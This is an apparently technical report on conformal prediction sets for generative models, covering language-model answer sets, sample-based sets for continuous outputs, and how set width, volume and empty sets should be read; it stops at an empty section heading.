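In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini produced a correct answer within 25 samples for about 85% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Returning all 25 samples for every problem therefore gives about 85% coverage. A threshold can only remove candidates, so no choice of score or threshold can raise coverage above that level.

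The problem shows up in the calibration scores if the user gives an infinite score to every question with no acceptable answer in the pool. If 150 of 1,000 calibration questions fail this way, only 850 scores are finite. The procedure for 90% coverage uses the 901st smallest score as its threshold, so the threshold is infinite. The smallest α with a finite threshold is 151/1,001, or about 0.151. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, give almost the same minimum, 150/1,001, and warn against leaving the failed questions out of the calibration set.

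If calibration leaves out questions whose pool contains no acceptable answer, the threshold is finite, but the 90% coverage applies only to questions whose pool contains one. Overall coverage is about 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, which is lower than the 85% from returning the whole pool.

Taking more samples helps only if the model sometimes produces an acceptable answer. If each sample is acceptable with probability p, independently of the others, then all m samples fail with probability (1−p)^m. Reaching a 90% chance of at least one acceptable sample takes 4 samples when p is 0.5, 11 when p is 0.2 and 45 when p is 0.05.

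### Deciding when to stop sampling

Conformal Language Modeling, the method of Quach and colleagues, builds the pool one sample at a time and uses three thresholds:

1. Reject a new sample if its length-normalised likelihood is too low.
2. Reject it if it is too similar to a sample already in the set.
3. Stop when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

An ordinary conformal quantile can set only one threshold, so the method tests many combinations of the three thresholds. For each combination, it counts how often the output sets for the calibration examples lack an acceptable answer, then uses a statistical test to check whether the true failure rate could exceed the user's limit. It keeps the combinations that pass after correcting for the number of tests, and chooses one that gives small sets with few wasted samples. With 95% probability over the draw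 of calibration data, the chosen combination keeps the failure rate within the limit. This is stronger than the usual conformal guarantee, which holds only on average over such draws.

Quach and colleagues tried the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The observed failure rates stayed within the limits. For trivia, stopping rules that used the model's likelihoods gave sets less than half the size, averaged over the range of limits, of those from a rule that took a fixed number of samples. For the longer texts, the fixed-number rule gave competitive set sizes but wasted more samples. Using likelihoods therefore helped most clearly on the task with the shortest answers, where length and wording cause the fewest problems for the NLL.

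The disadvantage is that if no combination passes, the method returns nothing useful for any question. In the MATH experiment of Shahrokhi and colleagues, it failed completely until the error limit reached 20%, and it worked in every trial only once the limit reached 25%, even though the pools allowed an error rate of about 15%. The filters cause part of this gap by sometimes rejecting correct answers.

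SCOPE-Gen, by Kladny and colleagues, calibrates its stages one after another. It samples a pool of answers, then filters the pool for quality and diversity, using an ordinary conformal threshold at each stage. The probability that an acceptable answer remains at the end is the product of the stages' success rates, so three stages need about 96.5% each for 90% overall. Calibrating the stages in sequence can greatly reduce the number of answers that someone has to check during calibration, which matters when a radiologist does the checking.

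### Predicting how many samples a question needs

Generative Prediction Sets, a method by Shahrokhi and colleagues, predicts from the question alone how many samples the model will need to get an acceptable answer, so the number is fixed before the model generates anything. The set can't be wider than this number, but it can be narrower because repeated samples count only once.

A small predictor first estimates p, the probability that a single sample is acceptable. The method converts p into a number of samples with the formula ln α / ln(1−p), rounded up. On the calibration questions, it records how many more samples were needed than the formula predicted, and adds the conformal quantile of these shortfalls to every new prediction. Suppose α is 0.1 and the quantile is 3. A question with an estimated p of 0.2 gets 11 + 3 = 14 samples. A question with an estimated p of 0.08 would need 28 +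 3 = 31. If the budget is 25, the method abstains on that question, which formally means it returns every possible string.

The simplest predictor is a linear regression on the log-probability of the prompt, which is the NLL of the question with its sign reversed, not the NLL of any answer. It measures how familiar the question's wording is to the model. This is only indirectly related to difficulty, but the predictor gave results similar to those of Conformal Language Modeling in the MATH experiment. A neural network that used a model's internal activations did better on most tasks but worse on a programming benchmark, probably because it had only 150 training examples there.

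Abstentions count as covered because the method then returns the set of all strings, which contains the correct answer. Coverage alone therefore does not show how often the method returns a useful set. With α near 0.1, the neural-network version returned a finite set containing a correct answer for at least 45% of questions on GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH and TriviaQA (trivia questions). Abstentions made up the rest of the coverage. Abstaining cannot add a correct answer to a pool that lacks one, but it lets the method skip hard questions and still answer the others, which Conformal Language Modeling cannot do.

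### Scoring the reference answer directly

*COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids infinite scores by adding the reference answer to the pool of candidates whenever the model fails to sample it. It then calculates each candidate's sequence probability by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. With Llama-3-8B and a 90% target, coverage was between 87% and 90% on four question-answering datasets, and sets contained 1.5 to 4.2 answers on average.

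Scoring the reference directly is a sound way to calibrate an NLL threshold. But the procedure, as the paper describes it, also adds the reference to each test question's candidate pool. In real use, nobody has the reference for a new question, so the coverage ceiling applies again. The reported figures show how well the threshold separates candidates when the correct one is always present, not the coverage a user could expect.

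The ceiling may explain LofreeCP's results in the same paper's comparison. LofreeCP, which relies on how often each answer appears among the samples, had coverage between 64% and 65% for every target from 68% to 75%. That would be expected if about 35% of its pools lacked the correct answer, though the paper's explanation is a weakness of the method.

COPU's score also isn't simply a transformed NLL, because it passes the sequence probabilities in a pool through a softmax, which exponentiates each one and divides by the total. Since the inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the softmax brings them closer together. For example, two candidates with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 become 0.71 and 0.29. For long answers, every sequence probability is close to zero, so each of m candidates gets about 1/m, and the score depends mainly on how many distinct strings the pool contains.

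The paper also compares this score with APS. For Llama-3-8B, APS raised average coverage from 89% to 98% and average set size from 2.6 to 3.7. Because APS exceeded the target coverage, it is hard to compare the two scores' efficiency fairly by set size.

### Sets of meanings

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) builds sets whose members are groups of answers with the same meaning. The method asks the model for five rephrasings or clarifications of a question and samples ten answers to each. It then turns the 50 answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

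The first answer starts a cluster, and every answer with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it joins. The first answer left over starts the next cluster, and this repeats until none remain. Each cluster's share of the 50 samples estimates the probability of that meaning. The score of the correct cluster is the total share of the clusters ranked above it, adjusted for the amount of disagreement between samples. This is a version of APS that leaves out the cluster's own probability.

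Azizi calls a question matchable if one of its clusters matches the reference answer. The share of matchable questions is the coverage ceiling. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with a target of 90%:

| Dataset | Matchable questions | Coverage | Average number of meanings in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
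| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

On three of the four datasets, the method's coverage reached the ceiling exactly but still fell far short of the target. The sets were narrow because the 50 samples contained few distinct meanings. Average width was almost the same on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, but coverage was 37% on SimpleQA and 81% on TriviaQA. With the same sampling budget, the ceiling (the share of matchable questions) rose only from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B.

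Azizi also trained a classifier to predict from the question whether it would be matchable, and calibrated only on the questions the classifier selected. If a share ρ of those are unmatchable, coverage among them lies between 1−α−ρ and 1−ρ. For α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.12, that is between 78% and 88%. Averaged over many combinations of models and datasets, coverage was 74% among the selected questions and 65% among all questions. Selection therefore helps users who are willing to leave some questions unanswered, but coverage is still well short of 90%.

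Changing the clustering rule can change the set width even when the model's answers are identical. A similarity limit that is too loose can merge "1912" with "1913", which makes the set narrower and less informative, while one that is too strict can count two wordings of the same answer separately.

### Sets for the next token

Predicting only the next token is an easier problem. The vocabulary is finite and the model assigns every token a probability, so the split procedure works without a pool or search. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested it with Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, on the first token of answers to reading-comprehension questions.

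Standard APS produced sets averaging 847 tokens, with 91.2% coverage. The sets were large because reaching the threshold of 0.985 took hundreds of improbable tokens. Removing about 78% of the vocabulary, mostly tokens whose probability never exceeded 0.00001 in a separate sample, reduced the average to 142 tokens. Sharpening the model's probabilities as well reduced it to 4.3, with 89.7% coverage.

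The figure of 4.3 deserves some caution because it comes from one small model, and the paper used the same data to choose the amount of sharpening and to set the threshold. More worryingly, a slightly stronger setting gave only 72.3% coverage. Any fixed amount of sharpening defines another score, so recalibrating the threshold should bring coverage back to about 90%. A shortfall this large suggests that the experiment did not follow the procedure as described. The paper also does not compare its results with the plain NLL score, which excludes improbable tokens without trimming the vocabulary.

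A next-token set also contains possible next tokens rather than answers. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the set was "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". Its width of 4 reflects uncertainty about how to begin the sentence, and is little evidence of whether the model can name the capital correctly. Next-token sets also combine poorly into sets of full answers. With the stepwise method of Deutschmann and colleagues, a 90% level per token would guarantee only about 0.5% coverage for a 50-token answer.

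### What width counts

Set widths from different methods are not comparable, because the methods count different things. Suppose a model gives 20 samples for one question. There might be 12 distinct strings, of which 7 remain after removing near-duplicates, and the samples might have only 3 distinct meanings, so a width of 12, 7 or 3 could describe the same uncertainty.

| Construction | What width counts | What the user needs from the model |
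|---|---|---|
| Full NLL level set | All strings at or below the threshold, usually too many to list | Log-probabilities for any given text |
| Calibrated beam | Strings that survive the search | Log-probabilities at every step |
| Conformal Language Modeling | Sampled strings left after filtering | Samples and their log-probabilities |
| Generative Prediction Sets | Distinct sampled strings | Samples, plus features of the prompt |
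| COPU | Distinct candidate strings | Log-probabilities for any given text |
| Matchability-aware sets | Clusters of samples with similar meanings | Samples only |
| Next-token sets | Tokens | The full distribution over the vocabulary |

### Working without log-probabilities

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can compute all the quantities in the table. With a hosted model, this depends on which log-probabilities the provider returns. Log-probabilities for the tokens a model generates are enough to score its samples, but calibration on reference answers requires log-probabilities for text that the user supplies. A service may offer only one of these, or neither. Some of the methods above also need log-probabilities for more than the few most probable tokens at each position. Access can differ between models from the same provider, so users have to check the particular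 model and endpoint.

When only samples are available, the natural substitute for the NLL is minus the logarithm of an answer's share of the samples. If 30 of 50 samples mean the same thing, the share is 0.60 and the estimated score is 0.51 nats. Counting answers by meaning adds up paraphrases automatically. But the smallest nonzero share with 50 samples is 0.02, which gives a score of 3.9 nats. An answer with a probability of 0.001 and one with a probability of 10^(−10) will usually both be missing from the samples, so the score does not distinguish them. The estimate also depends on the sampling temperature and the wording of the prompt, because changing either changes the distribution the samples come from.

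The log-probabilities can also come from a different model. Shahrokhi and colleagues used Phi-2, a small open model, to predict how many samples GPT-4o-mini would need. A small model could also score a larger model's answers, because the rank argument holds whichever model produces the score. Coverage would still hold, up to the limit set by the pool, but the width would partly reflect the small model's uncertainty.

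Other scores are possible when more than the model's log-probabilities are available. *Beyond Surface Statistics* uses a model's internal layers to compare the average NLL of an answer's tokens with and without the question. An answer scores well if the question makes it much more probable. A stock phrase that would be likely after any question does not score well, but it could easily enter the set if the score were plain NLL.

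## How does it work for images, trajectories and other continuous outputs?

For continuous outputs, the practical difference between models is whether the user can compute the density q(y|x).

A normalising flow makes this possible. It draws random noise z from a simple distribution, such as a standard normal, and turns it into an output y with an invertible function. To score a given y, the user runs the function backwards to find its z and corrects for how much the function stretches space there:

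−log q(y|x) = −log p(z) + log |det J|,

where p is the density of the noise and J is the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to z. If y = 3z, then y = 3 comes from z = 1. The noise scores 1.42 nats, the stretching adds ln 3 = 1.10, and y scores 2.52. A model that predicts the density of a trajectory one position at a time is also easy to score, because the NLLs of the positions add up like those of tokens.

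Other models mainly supply samples. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce outputs that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and it has no density formula. Diffusion models turn noise into an image in small denoising steps, and many have no density that is easy to compute. *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classes these models as intractable. It classes flow matching, which moves noise towards data along a learned velocity field, as tractable, although its experiments use only samples from such a model.

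### From samples to a union of balls

*Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduced probabilistic conformal prediction (PCP), a method for models of this kind. Its score is the distance from an output to the nearest of M samples from the model. Yang and colleagues show that this score is approximately an NLL.

Centre an identical Gaussian (a bell-shaped density) with standard deviation σ on each sample ŷₘ, and average them:

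q̂(y|x) = (1/M) Σₘ N(y; ŷₘ, σ²I).

1. The NLL of this estimate is minus the logarithm of a sum. Keep only the largest term, which comes from the nearest sample. This raises the score by at most ln M, or 3.4 nats for 30 samples, and by almost nothing for most outputs if σ is much smaller than the gaps between samples.
2. The score is now D²/(2σ²) plus a constant, where D is the distance from y to the nearest sample. The constant depends only on M, σ and the number of output dimensions.
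3. All of these are the same for every input, so ranking outputs by this score is the same as ranking them by D. The user never has to choose σ.

For each calibration case, the user draws M samples from the model and records the distance from the true output to the nearest one. The conformal quantile of these distances is a radius r. The prediction set for a new input contains every point within r of at least one of M fresh samples, so it is a union of balls. The rank argument still applies because every case gets its samples in the same way, but coverage now also averages over the random samples, and two runs on the same input can return different sets.

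Suppose r is 0.4 and three samples land at 2.0, 2.5 and 9.0. The set is [1.6, 2.9] together with [8.6, 9.4], with a total width of 2.1. A single interval covering both regions would have a width of 7.8.

The width also can't exceed 2.4, the combined length of three intervals of length 0.8. Once the samples are far enough apart that the intervals don't overlap, spreading them further doesn't change the width, so width reflects the model's uncertainty on a new input only up to that point.

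Wang and colleagues tested PCP on New York taxi trips, using the pickup time and place to predict where a passenger gets off. With 1,000 samples per trip, the sets picked out downtown Manhattan and the two airports, LaGuardia and JFK. Their average area was 0.0089 in latitude–longitude units, compared with 0.0245 for a method that predicts one interval per coordinate. Coverage was 90% for PCP and 87% for the other method, on only 200 test trips.

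Using a single radius for all inputs can make coverage uneven. On two datasets of Facebook comment counts, PCP covered 90% of cases overall but only 82% in the worst-covered slice of inputs, compared with 89% for one competing method. This is likely because samples for hard inputs lie further apart, leaving larger gaps where the true output can fall. An inaccurate model also makes every set wider, since true outputs far from all the calibration samples increase r. Wang and colleagues warn that such sets may be too wide to be informative.

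PCP also puts a full-sized ball around every outlying sample. If the model's density is available, the variant HD-PCP draws extra samples and discards those with the lowest density before measuring distances. On hourly bike rentals, this reduced the average width from 128 to 103 while coverage stayed at 90%.

### Clusters and ellipsoids

CP4Gen, the method of Yang and colleagues, deals with outlying samples without needing the density. It sorts the M samples into K clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that puts each point in the cluster with the nearest centre. It then fits a Gaussian to each cluster, with the cluster's own mean μₖ, covariance Σₖ and share of the samples wₖ. The score again keeps only the largest term:

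s(x, y) = −log maxₖ wₖ N(y; μₖ, Σₖ).

An output enters the set through cluster k if its squared distance from μₖ, measured in the cluster's own standard deviations, is at most

2(τ + ln wₖ) − ln det(2πΣₖ).

This describes an ellipsoid, so the set is a union of at most K ellipsoids. Clusters with few samples get small ellipsoids or none. For example, a one-dimensional output might have a threshold of 2.5 nats and 30 samples in two clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the clusters have 27 and 3 samples, the larger one gets an interval of 1.72 on either side of its mean. The smaller one gets nothing because its limit is negative, whereas PCP would surround all three of its samples. If the clusters have 15 samples each, both get an interval of 1.33 on either side of their means.

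With K = 1, the set is a single ellipsoid. With K = M, every sample is its own cluster, and the method becomes PCP once the same small constant is added to each covariance. Yang and colleagues try a few values of K and keep the one that gives the smallest sets on data outside the calibration set, because choosing K on the calibration scores would undermine the coverage guarantee.

They compared the methods at a 90% target with 30 samples per input. They also counted the convex pieces in each set, a measure they call structural complexity. A wind-farm operator can use a forecast of 10 to 20 metres per second more easily than one made of four intervals separated by tiny gaps that may only be sampling noise. PCP sets always have 30 pieces by this measure, because it counts each ball separately even when balls overlap.

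| Output | Coverage, PCP | Coverage, CP4Gen | Volume, PCP | Volume, CP4Gen | Pieces, CP4Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Gaussians (simulated) | 90% | 88% | 1.48 | 0.97 | 5 |
| S-curve (simulated) | 90% | 87% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 3 |
| Facebook comments | 91% | 91% | 12.92 | 10.24 | 1 |
| Bike rentals | 90% | 90% | 147.22 | 120.93 | 1 |
| Medical spending | 91% | 91% | 32.04 | 31.16 | 1 |
| Taxi drop-offs | 90% | 90% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 30 |
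| Rainfall, two hemispheres | 85% | 84% | 0.0082 | 0.0072 | 1 |
| Rainfall, Miami and Key West | 91% | 91% | 5.83 | 5.42 | 1 |

The real datasets give the fairest comparison, because part of the gain on the simulated ones came with lower coverage. At equal coverage, CP4Gen's sets were 21% smaller for Facebook comments and 18% smaller for bike rentals, but only 3% smaller for the medical survey. On taxi trips the best K was 30, so CP4Gen offered no advantage.

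The reduction in pieces is larger and more consistent. For a one-dimensional output, though, a single piece is an interval around the sample mean. This interval is easy to read, but it can't show that the output will probably be either low or high and not in between.

Yang and colleagues write that CP4Gen helps more when the outputs are correlated, citing reductions in set volume of 14% for the two nearby cities and 6% for the hemispheres. The reductions calculated from the volumes in their table are about 7% for the cities and 12% for the hemispheres, so this experiment doesn't support the claim. The hemisphere sets also fell short of 90% coverage. Calibration used simulated years up to 2014 and testing used 2015 to 2100, so the cases were not exchangeable. That is a plausible cause of the low coverage, although the other rainfall outputs used the same split and their coverage was between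 88% and 92%.

HD-PCP, which also uses the samples' densities, gave smaller sets than CP4Gen on 10 of 16 datasets, but the difference was usually small and its sets had many more pieces. So computing the density is still worthwhile for a user who can do it and cares mainly about volume.

### The smallest set depends on the units

Level sets have the smallest average volume when the model is correct, but volume depends on the scale on which the user measures the output. Suppose the natural logarithm of y follows a standard normal distribution, as incomes or waiting times sometimes roughly do after rescaling. The shortest set that holds 90% of the probability is then different for y and for ln y:

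| Set for y | Coverage | Length in y | Length in ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.04, 3.61], shortest in y | 90% | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| [0.19, 5.18], shortest in ln y | 90% | 4.99 | 3.29 |

The first set includes 0.1 and excludes 5, and the second does the reverse. On the y scale, 0.1 has an NLL of 1.27 nats and 5 has an NLL of 3.82. On the log scale, their NLLs are 3.57 and 2.21. Taking logarithms squeezes large values together, which raises their density, and spreads small values apart, which lowers it. Neither set is wrong, so the user has to decide whether differences or ratios in y matter more.

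Switching from metres to centimetres doesn't change which outputs are in the set, because it adds ln 100 = 4.61 nats per output dimension to every score and to the threshold.

Changing units changes the prediction sets if the conversion factor varies between inputs. For a model that predicts share prices, switching from dollars to percentages of the current price lowers the NLL for a $1,000 share by 4.61 nats relative to a $10 share. Because the same threshold applies to all shares, sets for expensive shares become wider relative to sets for cheap ones.

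PCP uses ordinary distance, so even a fixed unit conversion affects it if the conversion factor differs between output dimensions. Near New York, a degree of latitude is about 111 km and a degree of longitude about 84 km, so a disc drawn in degrees is an ellipse on the ground.

### High density does not mean a typical output

If the brightness values in a 100 by 100 pixel image are independent standard normal noise around mid-grey, the image with the highest density is uniform grey. Its NLL is about 9,190 nats, compared with about 14,190 for a typical sample. Samples almost never look uniformly grey, because nearly all of them lie about √10,000 = 100 units from that image. Yet any NLL threshold high enough to include typical samples also includes the grey image, much as a threshold that includes a good translation can also include the empty string.

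This is consistent with the result about smallest volume, because the region around the grey image is so small that removing it would barely reduce the set's volume. But an output can be in the set without looking like the model's usual samples. A typicality score, which measures how far an output's NLL is from the average NLL, would exclude the grey image.

A related problem affects the density of inputs, q(x), which researchers have used to detect unfamiliar data. In an early study, Nalisnick and colleagues took image models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The house numbers did not stand out as outliers in the models' densities. One later explanation was typicality, as with the grey image, and another was that the models had estimated the true density badly.

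Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect density estimate would not be enough to identify anomalies, because density depends on how the data are represented. An invertible change of representation keeps all the information about an image, so it should not change whether the image is an anomaly. But such a change can stretch some regions and squeeze others so that every image has the same density, or so that the images' ranking by density is reversed. In two or more dimensions, it can also swap the densities of a normal image and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

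They give an example with pixel colours. Nearly all pixels are close to black, spread evenly over a region of colour space with a volume of 1,000. About one in a thousand is white and lies in a region with a volume of 1. Both groups have a density of about 0.001, so a density threshold doesn't separate them, even though the white pixels stand out to a viewer. The threshold would instead flag a particular very dark grey, whose density is 0.0001.

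This argument shows that density alone can't define an anomaly, but not why the models failed on house numbers. Other researchers blame estimation error. They argue that photographs of animals and of house numbers don't overlap, so a perfect model would give the house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight noise in the pixels makes every image possible under both distributions. Estimation error and the limits of density itself could both have contributed to the failure.

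The conformal score uses q(y|x), the density of the output given the input, rather than q(x), the density of the input itself. A model can give a sharply peaked q(y|x) for an input unlike anything in its training data. Re-encoding the output can change q(y|x), as the logarithm did, but re-encoding the input with an invertible function does not. Re-encoding does less harm here than in anomaly detection, because it can change which outputs are in the set but not the set's coverage.

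Dividing the model's density by a second density removes the dependence on units. If the score is −log [q(y|x)/b(y)], where b is a fixed background density over outputs, a change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend such ratios for anomaly detection because the ratios make the assumptions explicit. The user still has to choose b, and the sets are then small in probability under b rather than in volume.

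### Why volume is hard to read in high dimensions

Measuring a prediction set's volume becomes impractical long before the output is as large as an image. Wang and colleagues estimated areas with 100 grid positions per dimension, which takes 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10^20 in ten. For a dataset with eight outputs, they measured the sets only for pairs of outputs. Yang and colleagues reduced rainfall maps of 18,432 values to two to four numbers before building the sets.

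Even an exact volume would be hard to interpret. Widening a set by 1% in each of 18,432 dimensions multiplies its volume by about 10^80. Taking the d-th root of the volume, where d is the number of dimensions, reduces this factor to 1.01, but the result still doesn't describe the set's shape. A forecast of a car's position may be uncertain by 10 metres along the road and 0.1 metres across it, or by 1 metre in both directions. These two sets have the same area but may imply different risks of a collision.

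In high dimensions, the volume of a PCP set can also become almost independent of how spread out the samples are. Two balls whose centres are one radius apart share about 39% of their area in two dimensions, but less than a millionth of their volume in 100. The total volume in 100 dimensions is therefore close to M times the volume of one ball, whether the samples are one radius apart or five.

### Measuring the worst output in the set

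*Conformal Reliability* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces volume with the worst task quality inside the set. The user chooses a quality measure, such as how well a caption matches an image, and the method finds its lowest value among the set's members.

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses outputs into a short list of numbers (50 for captions) and reconstructs them.
2. In the compressed space, predict a boundary in each of many directions for a given input. Together these boundaries enclose a convex region.
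3. Use calibration cases to expand the region until it contains 90% of the compressed outputs.
4. Search the region for the point whose reconstruction has the lowest quality.

The set in this method covers the output the model will generate, not the true output. It describes how bad the model's output could plausibly be, so a 90% level here doesn't mean the same as in the rest of this report. The guarantee for reconstructed outputs assumes that the autoencoder reproduces their distribution, and in the experiments coverage failed when reconstruction was poor.

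Gao and colleagues compared four captioning models using CLIP similarity, a measure of how closely a text matches an image. BLIP-base had the lowest average (0.233) but the highest worst-case score (0.007). GIT-large had the highest average (0.255) and the third-highest worst-case score (−0.004). Among four text-to-image models, Kandinsky-2.2 had the highest average similarity and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had the highest worst-case score.

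These reversals show that an average can hide differences in the lower tail, but the captioning evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. All four worst-case scores lie between −0.008 and 0.007, so every model's set contains something almost unrelated to the image. The search also runs over numerical features rather than sentences, so the worst point may not correspond to any caption the model could write.

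Tian and Shen (2026), in *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data*, build a set meant to contain the true output and measure its size in task units. For each input, a generative model predicts the distribution of a dissimilarity score between the true caption and the model's caption. The set contains every caption whose dissimilarity from the model's caption is at most the predicted 90% quantile. This limit is easier to interpret than a volume, but coverage for each input depends on how accurate the predicted distribution is. They use extra labelled data to correct the remaining error.

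### Showing examples from the set

Some users need to see what the set contains. As with text, checking one hurricane track against the threshold τ is easy, but it doesn't reveal which other tracks are in the set. In *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions*, Harris (2026) generates examples from the set's boundary, where the score equals τ.

The method starts from any output and moves it along the gradient of the score S, the direction in which the score changes fastest:

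dy/dt = −λ (S(y) − τ) ∇S(y) / ‖∇S(y)‖².

An output moves inwards if its score is above the threshold τ and outwards if its score is below. The gap between the score and τ shrinks as e^(−λt), whatever the number of dimensions. With a starting score of 5, a threshold of 3 and λ = 14.5, the gap falls from 2 to about 0.000001 by t = 1. The method needs no further training, only a score with a usable gradient, such as the NLL from a normalising flow. Harris applies it to hurricane tracks, rainfall maps and physical equations.

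The method also requires a nonempty set, which the NLL doesn't guarantee. The examples depend on the starting points. If those points all lie near one group of plausible tracks, the forecaster may never see another group that is also in the set. Every example lies on the set's boundary, so a handful of them looks more extreme than the set as a whole.

Repeating the process at randomly chosen coverage levels gives a full predictive distribution, in which the 90% conformal set holds 90% of the probability. Many distributions do this, because the sets fix how much probability lies inside each boundary but not where along the boundary it falls. A risk estimate computed from the examples therefore depends partly on how the user chose the starting points, even when the sets' coverage is exact.

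## What does the width of a single set say about that input?

With a fixed threshold, the width of a prediction set depends only on q(y|x), the model's own distribution for that input, and not on the true output. Users tend to read a wide set as a sign that the model is unsure about the input and a narrow one as a sign that it is sure, but width can show at most the uncertainty in q(y|x), not whether the model is right.

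Suppose the probability cut-off is 0.10 and the model gives one answer a probability of 0.95. The set contains only that answer, so its width is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The coverage guarantee limits how often sets miss the right answer on average, but it is impossible to tell from this set alone whether it is one of the misses.

With the NLL, width is not even a reliable measure of the uncertainty the model states.

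### Width can shrink as stated uncertainty grows

If a model divides its probability equally among m outputs, then at a cut-off of 0.10 the set has width m when m is at most ten and is empty when m is eleven or more. Width can be just as misleading when the probabilities are unequal. If one output has a probability of 0.15 and seventeen others have 0.05 each, the set holds one output, as it does when the model gives one output a probability of 0.98.

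For continuous outputs the reversal is gradual. If the model predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

−log q(y|x) = (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

An output enters the set when this is at most τ. Solving for the distance from the mean gives an interval with

width = 2σ√(2τ − ln(2πσ²)).

If the expression under the root is negative, the set is empty. A larger standard deviation widens the interval through the factor outside the root, but it also narrows it by reducing the expression under the root, because a broader distribution has a lower peak and less of it stays above the cut-off.

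The table shows the result for τ = 2 next to two other common scores, the standardised residual |y − μ|/σ and the absolute residual |y − μ|. Their thresholds are set so that all three widths are equal at σ = 1.

| σ | Width, NLL | Model's probability for the NLL set | Width, standardised residual | Width, absolute residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 94% | 1.47 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 2.94 | 86% | 2.94 | 2.94 |
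| 1.79 | 3.58 | 68% | 5.26 | 2.94 |
| 2.5 | 2.87 | 43% | 7.35 | 2.94 |
| 3 | 0 (empty) | 0% | 8.82 | 2.94 |

The NLL interval is widest where 2τ − ln(2πσ²) = 1, which is at σ = e^(τ−1/2)/√(2π), or about 1.79. Its width falls to zero at σ = e^τ/√(2π), or about 2.95. A user who saw widths of 2.94 and 2.87 would think the two inputs were about equally uncertain, although the model's standard deviation is 2.5 times as large for the second.

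How much this matters depends on the calibration data. Suppose the model is correct and nearly all calibration inputs have the same standard deviation. At 90% coverage, the intervals start to shrink when a new input's standard deviation reaches 2.3 times the usual one, and they vanish at 3.9 times. At 80% coverage, they start to shrink at 1.4 times and vanish at 2.3, and at 99% the figures are about 17 and 28. More varied calibration inputs also raise the point where shrinking starts. In the earlier example, where half the inputs had a standard deviation of 1 and half had 3, the intervals would start to shrink only at a standard deviation of about 4.9. So width usually tracks stated uncertainty for inputs like those in the calibration set, but it can shrink as uncertainty rises for unusually uncertain inputs, where a warning would be most useful.

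The standardised residual avoids the reversal because it produces sets whose width grows in proportion to σ. The absolute residual gives every input a set of the same width, so the width of one set carries no information about that input.

The NLL's reversal helps keep sets small on average, because covering very uncertain inputs requires large sets. In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) extend the earlier optimality result. They show that, for any true distribution and sample size, the most efficient of all methods with valid coverage for exchangeable data is a conformal predictor that scores outputs by the inverse of their true conditional density. This score gives the same sets as the NLL of a perfect model.

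### What an empty set means

An NLL set is empty when even the model's most probable output falls below the probability cut-off. An empty set always misses the true output, so if coverage is 90%, at most 10% of the sets can be empty.

Some empty sets are unavoidable when the model's top output is right more often than the target coverage requires. Suppose the top output is right 93% of the time and the target is 90%. If every set included the top output, coverage would be at least 93%. To bring coverage down to 90%, the threshold has to exclude the top output for some inputs. Their sets are empty, because a threshold that excludes the most likely output also excludes all the others.

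*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports such a case on OrganAMNIST, a collection of abdominal scans. The probability score, which gives the same sets as the NLL, produced empty sets for 18.0% of the images, and its sets contained the true label for only 80.5%. Empty sets therefore account for nearly all of the missed 19.5%. A shortfall this large suggests that the calibration and test images were not exchangeable.

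These figures also show that the empty sets, which have a width of 0, marked the least reliable predictions. The model's top label was right for about 93.2% of all images. The non-empty sets contained the true label for 80.5% of all images, so at least 12.7 points must come from images with empty sets, which means the top label was right for at least 70% of those images. If every non-empty set held a single label, as it must when the cut-off is above 0.5, the top label was wrong for about 29% of the images with empty sets and 2% of the others.

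Under APS, an empty set can mean the opposite. The model is confident about the easy input in the earlier example, and in the version of APS with a random fraction, that input's top output scores anywhere between 0 and 0.98. With a threshold of 0.90, the set is empty by chance about 8% of the time. The hard input never gets an empty set, because its top output has a probability of 0.45 and can't score higher than that.

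The usual repair is to add the model's top output to every empty set, which never lowers coverage and ensures that every user receives an answer. But Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, point out that this removes the warning that an empty set gives. On OrganAMNIST, it would group predictions with an error rate of about 29% with predictions with an error rate of 2%, since all would have a width of 1. One remedy is to report the highest p-value of any candidate, called the credibility, next to the repaired set. At α = 0.1, the original set was empty exactly when the credibility is 0.1 or less.

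### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each input

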